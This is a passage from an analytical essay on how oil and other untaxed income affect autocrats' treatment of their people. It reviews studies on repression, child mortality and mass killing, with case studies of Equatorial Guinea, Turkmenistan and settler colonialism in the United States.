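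Suppressing coordination goods, such as newspapers and freedom of movement, also damages the economy, because merchants and employers need them as well as rebels. This reduces tax revenue, but a leader who lives on oil or foreign aid loses very little, so he is more likely to choose suppression. This applies especially to a leader with a small "winning coalition", the group whose support he needs to stay in office. He has to compensate his supporters for losing these goods too, and compensating two hundred officers costs much less than compensating half the electorate.

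Most of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's evidence is about how long leaders survive in office. In the working-paper version, they estimate that extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP roughly halves the risk that a leader with a small coalition will lose power. Extra oil income of the same size reduces the risk by about a fifth. The effects of oil and aid are not statistically significant in a model that includes both. A large increase in strikes, demonstrations and similar unrest over three years raises the risk by 20 to 30 per cent in most of the models. For leaders with large coalitions, most of whom run democracies, neither untaxed income nor unrest makes a discernible difference.

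These results show that untaxed income helps autocrats stay in power, but not how they use it. An oil-rich autocrat may stay in power by censoring the press, paying his generals well, or giving half the country government jobs. The companion paper, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, reports that governments with such income tend to react to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods, while governments without it tend to expand them.

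This conflicts with Eibl and Hertog's finding that oil-rich governments facing a mass movement put more children in school. Both could be partly right, since a ruler can build schools and clinics while banning political parties and censoring newspapers, as Gulf rulers have done. But education helps people organise, so the theory that oil-rich autocrats respond to danger by making organisation harder does not easily explain why so many of them built secondary schools.

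Findings on civil liberties also conflict. Arezki and Brückner (2009), in *Oil Rents, Corruption, and State Stability*, compared each of 31 oil exporters with itself over time between 1992 and 2005. When the price of a country's oil rose, corruption rose and political rights got worse, but civil liberties improved. They suggest that an elite restricts political rights so that nobody can vote to share out the oil money, and then relaxes civil liberties so that people don't fight for it. They found these effects only where the state had a large share in oil production.

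Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would have expected civil liberties to shrink. However, Arezki and Brückner removed price changes that affected every exporter in the same year, which left only differences due to the quality of each country's crude. That helps to rule out other causes but leaves rather little variation to work with. Oil may also change governments' behavior too slowly for this method to detect. *A Chinese resource curse?* (2015) found that oil states dependent on sales to the United States had worse human rights records between 1992 and 2010 than those dependent on China. The difference came from long-term trends, which the study attributes partly to the decades American buyers had already spent in those countries.

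### Child deaths and life expectancy

Oil gives a ruler more money for public services but less incentive to pay for them. These opposing effects complicate studies of public services, a problem that studies of violence mostly avoid. Suppose a government without oil raises $500 per person and spends a fifth of it, $100, on health, while a government with oil receives $3,000 per person and spends a twentieth, $150. The second government gives health a lower priority, but its people may live longer.

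Oxfam America's *Extractive Sectors and the Poor*, an early statement of the pessimistic view, reported that developing countries relying heavily on oil or mineral exports had higher child mortality and spent more on their armies than similar countries with more varied economies. Wigley (2017), in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, covered a longer period and 167 countries, each with more than 250,000 people. He found that countries with little petroleum did better at reducing deaths before the age of five, which he attributes to the incentives that different kinds of revenue create. His finding is about the rate of improvement, so it doesn't imply that child mortality rose in oil-rich countries.

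Lyatuu, Loss and colleagues (2021), in *Short-term effects of national-level natural resource rents on life expectancy*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used data from 186 countries and territories between 1970 and 2015, in five-year periods, and counted income from minerals, coal and forests as well as oil and gas. A badly run country might have both unhealthy people and few other industries, which would make resources look harmful. To avoid this problem, they used changes in world energy prices, which almost no country controls on its own. When prices rise, resource income rises most in the countries that depend on it most, so the researchers could check whether health then improved more there.

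By this method, doubling a country's resource rents as a share of GDP raised life expectancy by 2.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 4.4 per cent). Rents also raised government revenue. Lyatuu and colleagues think this revenue probably paid for more public services, but they did not trace the spending.

This estimate may not be reliable. An ordinary regression on the same data showed no effect of rents. When Lyatuu and colleagues left out sub-Saharan Africa, the effect fell to about a ninth of its size and was indistinguishable from zero. The overall result therefore seems to depend on the African countries, but the separate estimate for Africa is too imprecise to be useful, with a standard error more than two hundred times as large as the estimate itself. They also report that a one-standard-deviation rise in rents increases life expectancy by 6.72 per cent, or about one year,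 but average life expectancy in their data was 65, and 6.72 per cent of that is more than four years.

The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. Wigley compared petroleum-rich countries with countries that had little petroleum, so his result includes any effect that oil has on a ruler's incentives over several decades. Lyatuu and colleagues looked at the few years after a price rise, when the government has more to spend but its institutions have barely changed. A ruler who cares little about his people may still let some of a windfall reach the hospitals. Neither study measured how much a ruler could have spent on health but chose not to, which would be the best measure of neglect.

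Oil states also vary widely around the average effect, and Iqbal and Kiendrebeogo (2017), in *Why Do Some Oil-Rich Countries Perform Better Than Others?*, note such variation in their progress on child mortality and education. Bellinger and Fails (2021), in *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?*, studied only non-democracies and argue that the harm depends on how long a leader expects to stay in power. A leader who thinks he may be gone next year spends the oil money on supporters who can keep him in office this year, because a clinic that prevents deaths over the next twenty years does little for him. Their statistical results and a case study of Cameroon both fit this argument.

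If Bellinger and Fails are right, insecurity can make an oil-rich ruler less generous, at least when he fears the few people who could replace him. This agrees with the earlier comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, whose president mainly feared a coup. So when an oil state provides poorly for its people, the ruler's fear of insiders may be as much the reason as his indifference to everyone else.

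### Whether oil causes the harm

Bad government can make a country dependent on oil, which would produce the same correlations even if oil did no harm. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil. One also exports $30 billion of other goods, so oil makes up a quarter of its exports. The other has a government that robs and jails business owners, so it exports only $5 billion of other goods, and oil makes up two thirds. DeMeritt and Young's test would class only the second country as a fuel exporter, although both export the same amount of oil. Their more reliable result is therefore the one more exposed to reverse causation. Rents per head are less exposed, but governments still influence how much companies explore and how fast they pump. For example, a ruler who expects to lose power soon may extract oil too quickly.

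A related objection is that something in a country's history may explain both its reliance on resources and its politics. Haber and Menaldo made this case in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Most earlier studies compared different countries over fairly short periods, so they could not rule out the influence of lasting differences between, say, Saudi Arabia and Denmark that had nothing to do with oil. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to test whether each country became more authoritarian as it relied more on resources. They found that it did not, and in many of their models greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

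Their study was about regime type, so it doesn't directly contradict the findings on torture or child deaths. But their criticism of method applies to DeMeritt and Young, who also compared countries with one another. Controlling for region, wealth and the previous year's repression removes some of the lasting differences between countries, but perhaps not all.

Andersen and Ross replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that the relationship had changed over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then gained control, often by nationalising the industry. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found little sign of harm before that change but a marked tendency for oil to block transitions to democracy after about 1980. This is what one would expect if oil's effect depends on whether the ruler receives the money,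 since a government can still rely on taxes in a country with vast oil fields.

Lall (2017) supports Andersen and Ross. Many countries have gaps in their data, and when Lall filled these statistically, Haber and Menaldo's analysis also showed that oil harmed democracy after the nationalisations. Other researchers using similar data found the effect after 1980 too fragile to rely on, so the dispute is not settled.

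Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after their peak, 33 had become more democratic, but so had many countries without oil in the same decades. Relative to the general trend, democracy scores in the countries studied had risen by an average of 9 percentage points after fifteen years, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

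This is some of the better evidence that oil income affects how rulers behave, because the timing of falls in output depends heavily on geology. But war and mismanagement can also reduce output, and the same upheaval might bring down a dictator. Democracy is only an indirect measure of how rulers treat people, although democracies repress much less on average.

### Norway and earlier institutions

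Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that oil makes governments treat people badly. It is a major exporter of oil and gas, and its people are among the healthiest and freest in the world. Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, more than half a century before anyone found commercial quantities of oil in the North Sea. One interpretation is that oil harms people only where nobody can hold the government to account when the money arrives.

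However, Norway's government never stopped needing its people. It still taxes them heavily, and they can vote it out. It invests its petroleum income in a fund abroad, and under a 2001 rule it should spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected real return, currently estimated at 3 per cent a year. Norway is not a rentier state by Beblawi's definition, because rent doesn't predominate in its economy. It is an example of an oil-rich country whose government still depends on its people, not evidence that a ruler who can do without his people will treat them well.

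Norway was also rich, fairly equal and well educated before it found oil, and any of these might have protected it as much as its parliament did. Broader evidence on institutions is mixed. Nahapetyan's results suggest that only fully liberal democracies escape the increase in repression. Lyatuu and colleagues split their countries by rule of law, corruption and government effectiveness, and found no clear difference between the groups in how resource income affected life expectancy, but both estimates were imprecise.

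If the effect of oil depends on a country's prior institutions, studies that average over all countries understate oil's effect on people who have no hold over their ruler. DeMeritt and Young's main estimate is such an average. Controlling for democracy accounts for the lower level of repression in democracies, but it doesn't test whether oil has the same effect in Norway as in Libya.

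## Neglect in practice: Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan

A country's child death rate results from thousands of decisions, but the rate alone doesn't show who made them or why. Some of these decisions can be traced individually in Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan, two states with large oil or gas incomes. They include budget allocations and an order closing hospitals. Statistics for both countries are poor, partly because their rulers preferred poor statistics.

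### Macías: terror before oil

Equatorial Guinea is a small former Spanish colony in central Africa, made up of a piece of the mainland and several islands. It became independent in October 1968 with an elected president, Francisco Macías Nguema. After an attempted coup in March 1969, he began killing people he suspected of disloyalty, and continued until his deputy defence minister overthrew him in August 1979.

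Tufts University's case study of Macías's rule gives 20,000 to 50,000 deaths as the usual range, though some estimates reach 100,000. The population was about 300,000. Estimates of the number who fled mostly fall between 100,000 and 125,000, while Time's *A “miracle” man toppled* put it at perhaps 150,000. Far fewer deaths are documented. Prosecutors charged Macías with 80,000 murders, matching an estimate by exiles in Madrid, but the court convicted him of 500, and the investigation and trial produced a list of 474 victims. He had banned the collection of statistics, so nobody is likely to establish the true number.

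Macías saw plotters everywhere, and these killings came from that fear rather than from neglect. He had political prisoners executed before he travelled abroad, to discourage anyone from conspiring while he was away. Ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet died in his purges. His men often killed a suspect's family too, and sometimes attacked the whole village.

He also let public services collapse and deliberately destroyed some of them. He banned Western medicine as "un-African", outlawed private schools and prohibited the word "intellectual". By the end, the country had two doctors. According to Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven*, he kept the state's remaining revenue at his home and moved suitcases of cash into foreign accounts. When the cocoa plantations ran short of labour, *Time* reported, he forced 20,000 people onto them at gunpoint. His reign is therefore mainly evidence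 of how a ruler can treat people he both sees as a threat and needs for their work.

### What changed before the oil, and what changed with it

Teodoro Obiang, who overthrew Macías and still rules, had belonged to Macías's inner circle. Infobae's *El dictador que ganó todas las elecciones* (2026) recounts that he had run the capital's Black Beach prison, which was notorious for torture. Human Rights Watch and Tufts describe him as Macías's nephew, but the *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026), from Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that grades governments, calls him a trusted confidant from the same region and not a direct relative.

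The mass killing stopped as soon as Macías fell. Obiang's new government freed political prisoners, ended forced labour and had Macías shot. Oil production began only in 1991, and large revenues arrived after Mobil found the Zafiro field in 1995. Oil therefore can't explain why Obiang's rule has been so much less bloody than his predecessor's.

Several other things changed in 1979. Macías, whom most accounts describe as paranoid, gave way to the more calculating Obiang. Macías had relied on the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, while Obiang turned to Spain and France, and these new relationships brought foreign aid. Schools reopened, and life expectancy and child mortality began to improve while the country was still one of the poorest in Africa.

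Comparing Obiang's rule before and after the oil at least keeps the ruler the same. He was already taking public money in the 1980s. Between 1985 and 1990 the World Bank ran a $9.3 million project to lend money to coffee and cocoa farmers. Robert Klitgaard, an economist who lived in Equatorial Guinea at the time, wrote that the government, anticipating the loans, nationalised the best cocoa farms and handed them to the ruling elite, including the president. Many of the new owners never repaid their loans.

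Obiang already had his habits when oil gave him vastly more money to apply them to. Oil also freed him from depending on donors. Bertelsmann Stiftung argues that the regime reversed its cautious political opening of the early 1990s once oil money let it buy off its opponents and disregard the foreign agencies pressing for democracy. On this account, the people Obiang stopped needing were foreign officials, who had sometimes asked for things on his subjects' behalf.

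### Where the oil money went

Between 2009 and 2013, Equatorial Guinea's government received about $4 billion a year from oil and gas, and about $400 million from taxes and all other sources. In 2011 it spent $4.6 billion, of which roughly $140 million (3 per cent) went to education and $92 million (2 per cent) to health. Human Rights Watch, which assembled these figures from International Monetary Fund reports and leaked budgets, found that countries with similar income per head spent around 14 per cent on each. At that rate, the government would have spent about $640 million on health.

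In 1997 Obiang's government promised to devote 15 per cent of spending to education and science and 10 per cent to health, but it never came close to either target. It spent most of the money on construction instead. By the end of June 2011, it had spent over $80 million of that year's investment budget on sports, more than it had approved for sports for the whole year. It had spent $60 million on education, health and drinking water combined.

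The largest project was Oyala, a new capital in the jungle with a planned cost of $8 billion. The country already had two cities full of new ministry buildings. Obiang said in 2012 that he was building Oyala as a precaution, because both existing cities were on the coast, which left him exposed to a coup.

Even the money Equatorial Guinea spent on health and schools mostly didn't reach ordinary people. The government built two modern hospitals, staffed largely by foreigners, that charge more than most citizens can pay. At the public hospital in Malabo, staff regularly turned away patients who couldn't pay in advance. In 2008 the state spent $410 on each primary pupil and $11,435 on each student in higher education. About 40 per cent of teachers were officially "volunteers", whom parents paid directly.

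A budget rule explains some of this. It reserved oil revenue for physical investment, supposedly to benefit future generations, and required the government to cover running costs from taxes. Nurses' and teachers' wages therefore had to come out of the small tax take, however much oil the country sold. But the government often broke the rule, and could have done so to pay nurses.

Private gain probably explains more. Large public contracts went to companies partly owned by the president, his relatives or senior officials, and some businesspeople alleged that officials encouraged them to inflate their bills and pay kickbacks. A ruler can take a share of a cement contract more easily than a share of a midwife's salary. Investigators alleged that Obiang's eldest son, Teodorín, spent $110 million in the United States and €175 million in France within about five years. That is some $60 million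 a year, about two thirds of what the state spent on health in 2011. French courts later convicted him of laundering embezzled money, and he is now vice president.

The state Obiang inherited from Macías probably explains only part of the neglect. It had hardly any doctors, teachers or working offices, and no government could have turned oil money into good clinics quickly. Human Rights Watch accepts that this legacy was a heavy burden. But Obiang had two decades of oil money, and the foreign staff in the expensive hospitals show that he could hire people when he wanted to.

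The results were uneven. Child deaths put the country far behind Oman, and 42 per cent of primary-age children were out of school in 2012. The reported share of infants vaccinated against tuberculosis fell from 99 per cent in 1997 to 35 per cent in 2015. But maternal deaths fell by about two thirds between 1995 and 2015, faster than in most of the region, and the building programme left the country with better roads and a university campus.

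The World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion* (2025) found that nearly half of Equatorial Guinea's population lived below the national poverty line. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Equatorial Guinea 2025* cites another World Bank estimate, 57 per cent for 2024. Bertelsmann Stiftung puts health spending at 0.6 per cent of GDP, education at 0.9 per cent and social assistance at 0.1 per cent. Nearly nine people in ten have to leave home to fetch water, and power cuts sometimes shut down hospitals.

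Oil income has been falling since 2012, which offers a rough test of whether a ruler who may soon need taxpayers starts looking after them. So far Obiang hasn't. He has less money to do it with, and the World Bank notes that subsidies and state firms tie up much of what remains. He is also in his eighties and may not live to collect tax from children vaccinated this year, who won't start paying it for a couple of decades.

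### Whom Obiang still represses

Obiang's government neglects most people's health but pays close attention to anyone who might organise them. Gabriel Nsé, a former head of Obiang's military council, is the only politician in the past two decades to get hundreds of ordinary citizens to demonstrate. A military court sentenced him to 29 years in 2023. Obiang tolerates another opposition party, Convergence for Social Democracy, whose leaders are mostly professionals trained in Spain. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that many people regard them as powerless, which may be why the party is still legal. Even so, police arrested one of its former youth leaders, Joaquín Elo Ayeto, in August 2024, and according to Amnesty International his family still had no news of him at the end of 2025.

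Leaving the country doesn't always end the danger. Four exiled activists disappeared in South Sudan in 2019 and reappeared in detention in Equatorial Guinea. One of them, Julio Obama, died in prison in 2023 after accusing the authorities of torturing him. Spanish judges have been investigating one of the president's sons over the alleged abduction.

Macías killed relatives and neighbours because he had come to suspect nearly everyone. Obiang's police mostly pursue people who have done something political, while everyone else is left with poor clinics. Most of Obiang's subjects are neither useful nor threatening to him, and he deliberately hurts only those he has come to regard as a threat.

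### Niyazov's cuts in Turkmenistan

Turkmenistan is a mostly desert country in Central Asia, with about five million people in the mid-2000s and very large gas reserves. Saparmurat Niyazov ruled it from 1985, when it was still a Soviet republic, until he died in December 2006. Gas income made him far less dependent on a healthy and educated population than most rulers are, though he still needed some of his subjects' work because the country was one of the world's ten biggest cotton producers.

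In January 2004 Niyazov signed a decree dismissing 15,000 health workers from 1 March, including doctors, nurses and midwives. *The effects of dictatorship on health* (Rechel and McKee, 2007) reports that this was about a third of the medical workforce. Untrained military conscripts were to replace them. The same decree introduced fees for more kinds of treatment. Niyazov had already cut several thousand health jobs in 2001 to save money.

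On 28 February 2005, at a meeting with local officials, President Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan proposed closing the hospitals outside the capital, Ashgabat. "Why do we need such hospitals?" he said, according to a BBC report quoted by Human Rights Watch (2005). "If people are ill, they can come to Ashgabat." About 90 per cent of the population lived outside Ashgabat, in a country twice the size of Britain. He also ordered public libraries outside the capital to close.

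It is unclear how many hospitals closed. Eurasianet, a news site covering the region, later reported that he had shut all of them outside the capital, but Rechel and McKee found that, after protests from abroad, officials never fully carried out the order. Open Society Foundations noted at the time that restrictions on movement and the press made it hard for outsiders to check.

At the start of 2006, his government stopped paying pensions to roughly 100,000 elderly people, about a third of all pensioners, and reduced payments to some 200,000 more.

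Niyazov was not short of money. He reportedly controlled a $3 billion fund at Deutsche Bank in Frankfurt. Soon after the dismissals he announced a new $12 million building for the health ministry, shaped like the snake that symbolises medicine and paid for from the ministry's own budget. But he also supplied every household with free gas, electricity, water and salt, and in 2005 he announced a large reduction in the new medical fees. The gas and salt cost a state like his relatively little, and everyone noticed getting them.

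### What followed for health

Nobody can say how many people died because of these decisions. The government had stopped sending the World Health Organization most of its mortality figures after 1998, and the figures it published elsewhere were hard to believe. Officially, 14 babies in every thousand died before their first birthday, while UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated 81 for 2005.

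The World Health Organization put life expectancy in Turkmenistan at 60 in 2003, the lowest in Europe and Central Asia, although most of the country's Central Asian neighbours were much poorer. The mass dismissals came later, so they can't have caused this, and Turkmenistan's health figures had already been among the worst in the Soviet Union. Evidence of the cuts' effects is mostly testimony. A medical practitioner described people dying at home because they couldn't afford treatment, and by 2007 some parents were reluctant to take their children to doctors who had trained under Niyazov.

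Niyazov's successor, Gurbanguly Berdymukhammedov, restored the pensions in 2007 and, according to Eurasianet, put tens of millions of dollars into modernising health care. He had been Niyazov's health minister through the worst of the cuts. The state had as much gas as before and no greater need for its citizens' taxes, so the reversal suggests that the degree of neglect depended heavily on one man's preferences. But Berdymukhammedov was also a new ruler without an established following, and restoring pensions was an obvious way to win support.

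He kept up the secrecy. In 2020 the government closed the borders and stopped passenger trains while denying that the country had any COVID-19 cases, as *COVID-19 denial in Turkmenistan veiling the real situation* describes.

### When the state also blocks the alternatives

All three rulers also blocked some of the ways people could have made up for missing services, so their conduct counts as abandonment rather than leaving people alone.

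Macías went furthest. He let medicine collapse and then banned what remained of it. He also burned fishing boats and mined roads to stop people from leaving. At least a third of the population escaped anyway, which probably saved more people than anything else available to them.

Niyazov's government required exit visas for much of his rule. It dropped them in early 2004 under American pressure, but border officers kept turning back people named on unpublished lists. He allowed only a few independent organisations to work, and the state owned nearly all the health facilities. Officials also blocked help by denying that it was needed, which made it hard for foreign charities to offer treatment during epidemics. In 2004, according to opposition and exile groups, the health ministry secretly forbade doctors to record diseases such as cholera and measles. During a reported outbreak of plague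 that summer, a clinic worker said that staff who mentioned it would face arrest for revealing state secrets.

In Turkmenistan, international agencies could make up for some of the state's neglect, but only where Niyazov let them work. In those areas, the country iodised its salt sooner than any of its neighbours, kept most vaccination rates high and eliminated polio. With HIV, by contrast, the government reported no new infections after 2000, although heroin use was spreading fast, and many foreign-funded prevention projects for drug users and sex workers stopped. The comparison is imperfect because iodising salt is much easier than treating addiction, and Rechel and McKee doubt that mothers' and children's health improved overall.

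Obiang's restrictions are milder than Turkmenistan's. Most people can leave the country, though the government withholds passports from some activists. People who have the money can pay teachers and doctors, but the state keeps the oil income that could pay for both. It also restricts independent associations. The US-based group EG Justice warns that a new penal code creates an offence of "abusive exercise of fundamental rights", which could cover almost anything a charity does.

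On the island of Annobón, about 500 kilometres from the mainland, blocking the internet has itself harmed residents. They protested in 2024 because they believed dynamite blasting was damaging their homes and farmland. The government arrested dozens of them and cut off the internet. Fourteen months later, International IDEA's *Equatorial Guinea* (2025) reported that the shutdown was still in force and had stopped hospital and banking services for about 5,000 people, some of whom had left the island as a result.

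None of these cases shows what happens when a ruler withdraws services but otherwise leaves people alone. It is reasonable to think people would do better under such a ruler, but the evidence here is fragmentary and comes from three reigns that differed in many other ways.

### Whether neglect is a way of keeping people weak

A ruler who didn't care about his subjects would have no reason to stop them leaving. Macías destroyed boats to stop people leaving, so he doesn't count as neglectful by the earlier test of how a ruler would react if everyone emigrated. What looks like neglect may be a method of control, in which the ruler keeps people sick, ignorant and busy finding food so that they can't organise against him.

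Fear may partly explain the neglect of schooling. Macías said educated people were polluting the country with foreign culture, much as Sultan Said of Oman blamed schools for rebellion. Niyazov cut compulsory schooling from ten years to nine, let university enrolment shrink drastically and tried to close the rural libraries, which can't have cost much to run.

Illness is less useful to a dictator. Sick people may be too tired to protest, but a mother whose baby died because there was no nurse has a new grievance, and so do 15,000 dismissed health workers. Hardship can start a rebellion, as hunger and poverty helped to do in Dhofar.

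Looking at which services a ruler funds or cuts can help distinguish indifference from control. In most dictatorships, the crowds that most threaten the ruler are in the capital, so a ruler who wanted to weaken his opponents through illness would cut health care there. Niyazov kept the hospitals in Ashgabat and tried to close those in the countryside. Obiang spent nearly thirty times as much on a university student as on a primary pupil, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to keep potential opponents ignorant. Both rulers seem to have favoured the people who might matter to them and neglected the rest. When Obiang's government did cut university scholarships in 2015, students protested and the police used tear gas on them.

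It also helps to ask how hard a ruler fights to keep a harmful policy. Foreign criticism would probably not have softened the order if Niyazov had believed that rural hospitals endangered him. An observer interviewed by RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, called his statement about the hospitals "fairly casual" and worried mainly that overzealous officials would carry it out. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2005* (2005) mentions his "general policy of reducing government employment" in connection with the dismissal of more than 120 state media journalists, whose main job was to praise him. A ruler obsessed with control might also purge journalists, but the health workers seem to have lost their jobs to the same cost-cutting.

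A ruler's response to free help reveals more about his motives, because refusing it saves no money. An indifferent ruler would let a charity run a clinic at its own expense, while one who wanted people weak would refuse. Niyazov accepted some programmes that ran through his ministries, but he obstructed independent groups and anything that produced embarrassing information. He seems to have been trying to prevent independent organisation and bad publicity rather than to keep people unhealthy. Records of private conversations would settle more than this kind of inference can, as the British archives partly did for Oman, but few outsiders have seen such records for Equatorial Guinea or Turkmenistan.

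On present evidence, indifference and greed explain most of the shortages of nurses and vaccines, while fear explains most of the border closures, bans on associations and concealment of epidemics.

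## When unneeded people are in the way: expulsion and mass killing

People a ruler neither needs nor fears can still live on land he wants, use water he wants for something else, or have a claim to a share of the country's income. Few people lived above Equatorial Guinea's oil, which lies under the sea, or Turkmenistan's gas, most of which lies under desert. If the oil had been under crowded farmland, Obiang would have had a reason to clear the people off it, even though they were neither useful nor dangerous to him.

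A ruler can want to remove people who are in his way without wanting to exploit them or fearing them. If he wants a valley for a reservoir, he will want the villagers gone for as long as he wants the reservoir, even if he is sure they are harmless.

### A model of killing for income

*Strategic Mass Killings*, a working paper by the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), models when a group in power would gain income by killing or expelling people. The model country has two groups, which might differ in religion, ethnicity or class. Everybody works, and the government taxes what they produce. It also has income from a resource such as oil, which takes hardly any labour to extract. The groups may fight for control of the government, and whichever ends up in power decides how to divide the revenue and how many members of the other group to eliminate. The model treats killing and expulsion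 alike because both make the other group smaller.

The group in power would like to keep all the revenue, but it has to give the weaker group some minimum. If L of the country's N people belong to the weaker group, that group gets f × L/N of the revenue, where f is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how fair the division is. If f is 1, its members get as much per head as everyone else, and if f is 0, they get nothing.

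Eliminating people has two effects on the group in power. It lowers L/N, so the survivors are entitled to a smaller share. It also loses the taxes the victims would have paid. If each person pays T in tax and the resource brings in R, the weaker group pays T × L and receives f × L/N × (TN + R). Eliminating the whole group pays if its members receive more than they contribute, which works out as:

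f > TN / (TN + R)

The right-hand side is the proportion of government revenue that comes from taxes. If taxes supply 80 per cent of revenue, elimination is profitable only if the weaker group has to get more than 80 per cent of an equal share. If taxes supply only 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 10 per cent of an equal share. High resource income and low labour productivity both reduce the proportion that comes from taxes, so both make killing more profitable, but it is never profitable when there is no resource income.

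### An invented example

In an imaginary country of 10 million people, 6 million Uplanders run the government and the other 4 million people are Lowlanders. Each Uplander pays $2,000 a year in tax, and oil brings in another $10 billion. The Lowlanders must receive half of an equal per-person share, which is 20 per cent of all revenue, including $2 billion of the oil money. At first they also pay $2,000 each, but then the value of their work falls, perhaps because the crop they grow loses its market. The totals below are in billions of dollars.

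| Tax paid by each Lowlander | Total revenue | Lowlanders pay | Lowlanders receive | Uplanders keep | Uplanders would keep with no Lowlanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 30 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 22 |
| $1,000 | 26 | 4 | 5.2 | 20.8 | 22 |
| $0 | 22 | 0 | 4.4 | 17.6 | 22 |

In the first row the Uplanders would lose $2 billion a year by getting rid of the Lowlanders. In the second they would gain $1.2 billion, and in the third $4.4 billion. The Lowlanders' numbers, peacefulness and claim on the oil are the same in every row. The Uplanders would profit from eliminating them once each Lowlander pays less than $1,375. The example lets only the Lowlanders' productivity fall, whereas Esteban and colleagues assume in their model that both groups are equally productive. They remark that if productivity differed, the less productive group would be more likely to become the victim.

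The group in power gains very little by killing only a few people. In the second row, removing the first million Lowlanders would gain the Uplanders only about $33 million a year, while removing the last million would gain them about $640 million. As the population shrinks, oil money per head rises, so each remaining Lowlander is entitled to more and the Uplanders save more by removing him. The model therefore predicts that the group in power will either kill no one or kill as many as it can without foreign armies stepping in.

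The only cost of killing in the model is lost production. In the second row, killing or expelling 4 million people would raise the Uplanders' revenue by about 6 per cent. But they would have to pay soldiers to do it, some Lowlanders would fight back, and many Uplanders would presumably refuse to take part. So the formula gives the conditions under which a group would profit from mass killing, and most governments that meet them never attempt it.

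### Why the group in power doesn't simply stop paying

If the Uplanders resent the Lowlanders' share, they could cut it to nothing, which is much easier than killing 4 million people. The model rules this out by assuming a minimum share. Esteban and colleagues justify that assumption by the danger that the losers will rebel again, the country's commitment to democracy, and foreign governments that make aid or trade conditional on decent treatment.

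The model therefore predicts that if outsiders press a brutal government to share its income fairly, they raise f and may make killing more attractive than discrimination. Esteban and colleagues would prefer outsiders to threaten military intervention against mass killing, because in their model such threats reduce both the likelihood of massacres and the number of victims.

It also limits what the model can explain about people who are neither useful nor threatening. If nobody will defend their claim to a share of the oil income and they can't defend it themselves, f is 0, and the government gains nothing by killing them because it can keep their share anyway. On this logic, a ruler who had taken their share would have no further reason to bother with them.

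A ruler can cancel a payment to people without touching them, but to use the land they live on, he usually has to move them. A family living in a valley uses it whether or not anyone recognises its right to be there.

### Tests on countries and ethnic groups

About 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War have killed between 12 and 25 million civilians. Esteban and colleagues take these figures from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, and also use its data in their tests. They describe the usual threshold for a mass killing as 50,000 civilian deaths.

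They tested the theory by comparing countries and by following individual ethnic groups over time to see which were most likely to suffer massacres and forced resettlement. The published version, also called *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015), uses a more elaborate model and reports that both sets of tests confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. Earlier studies had mostly found that autocracies commit more mass killings than democracies. In the 2010 tests, that difference was no longer significant once the economists allowed for the possibility that killing in one year makes killing in the next more likely, and for some unmeasured differences between countries.

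Wars between states give the theory some indirect support. Between 1960 and 2000, about a third of civil wars (50 out of 152) involved mass killings, but none of the 23 interstate wars did. If interstate wars had carried the same risk, the chance of finding none in 23 would be about one in ten thousand. Esteban and colleagues explain that foreigners have no claim on the winner's treasury, so the winner has no need to reduce their numbers. But civil wars differ in other ways that could matter as much. Rebels often live among civilians and depend on them for food, which gives an army a reason to attack civilians.

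That alternative explanation is a problem for the other results too. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), reviewed by Esteban and colleagues, found that mass killing is especially likely when guerrillas are strong and have popular support, which suggests that governments kill from fear. Oil can increase that fear by giving rebels more to fight for, and governments have stepped up repression after oil discoveries before any oil revenue arrived. One would therefore expect an association between oil and massacres whether governments kill people who have a claim on the oil or people who might seize it.

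Esteban and colleagues' main example, Darfur in western Sudan, shows how hard it is to separate the killing of people a government doesn't need from the killing of people it fears. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, Sudanese workers produced little, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, which would have given neglected regions a stronger claim to a share of the oil revenue. From 2003, government-backed militias killed between 70,000 and 400,000 people and drove another 1.8 million from their homes. But the campaign began after rebels in Darfur had attacked government forces, so the government also had an obvious reason to fear the region.

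### Native Americans

The dispossession of Native Americans is the best-known case of people whom a more powerful society wanted out of the way, and writers on AI often cite it. Wright used it to distinguish oppression that needs its victims from oppression that doesn't. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe developed a fuller theory from the same distinction in his essay *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). He argued that settlers eliminated indigenous people primarily to gain access to territory, and used race and religion to justify it. Settlers intended to stay for good, so the pressure on indigenous people continued long after the first invasion.

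Wolfe used "elimination" to cover expulsion, confinement to reservations, the removal of children to boarding schools, and the break-up of communal land into private plots that settlers could buy, as well as killing. All of these reduced the number of people who could claim land as members of an indigenous nation. Although the wars between Native Americans and the United States were almost over by 1887, the General Allotment Act of that year and related policies reduced Native American landholdings from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

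Wolfe found further evidence in American rules about race. A child with one enslaved black parent was often legally black even if the rest of the family was white, and any child of an enslaved mother added to her owner's property. For Native Americans, officials often required a minimum proportion of Native ancestry, so intermarriage reduced the number of people with a claim to land. Americans thus used a broader definition for the group whose labour they wanted than for the group whose land they wanted. The pattern fits his theory well, though tribes later adopted ancestry rules for their own reasons.

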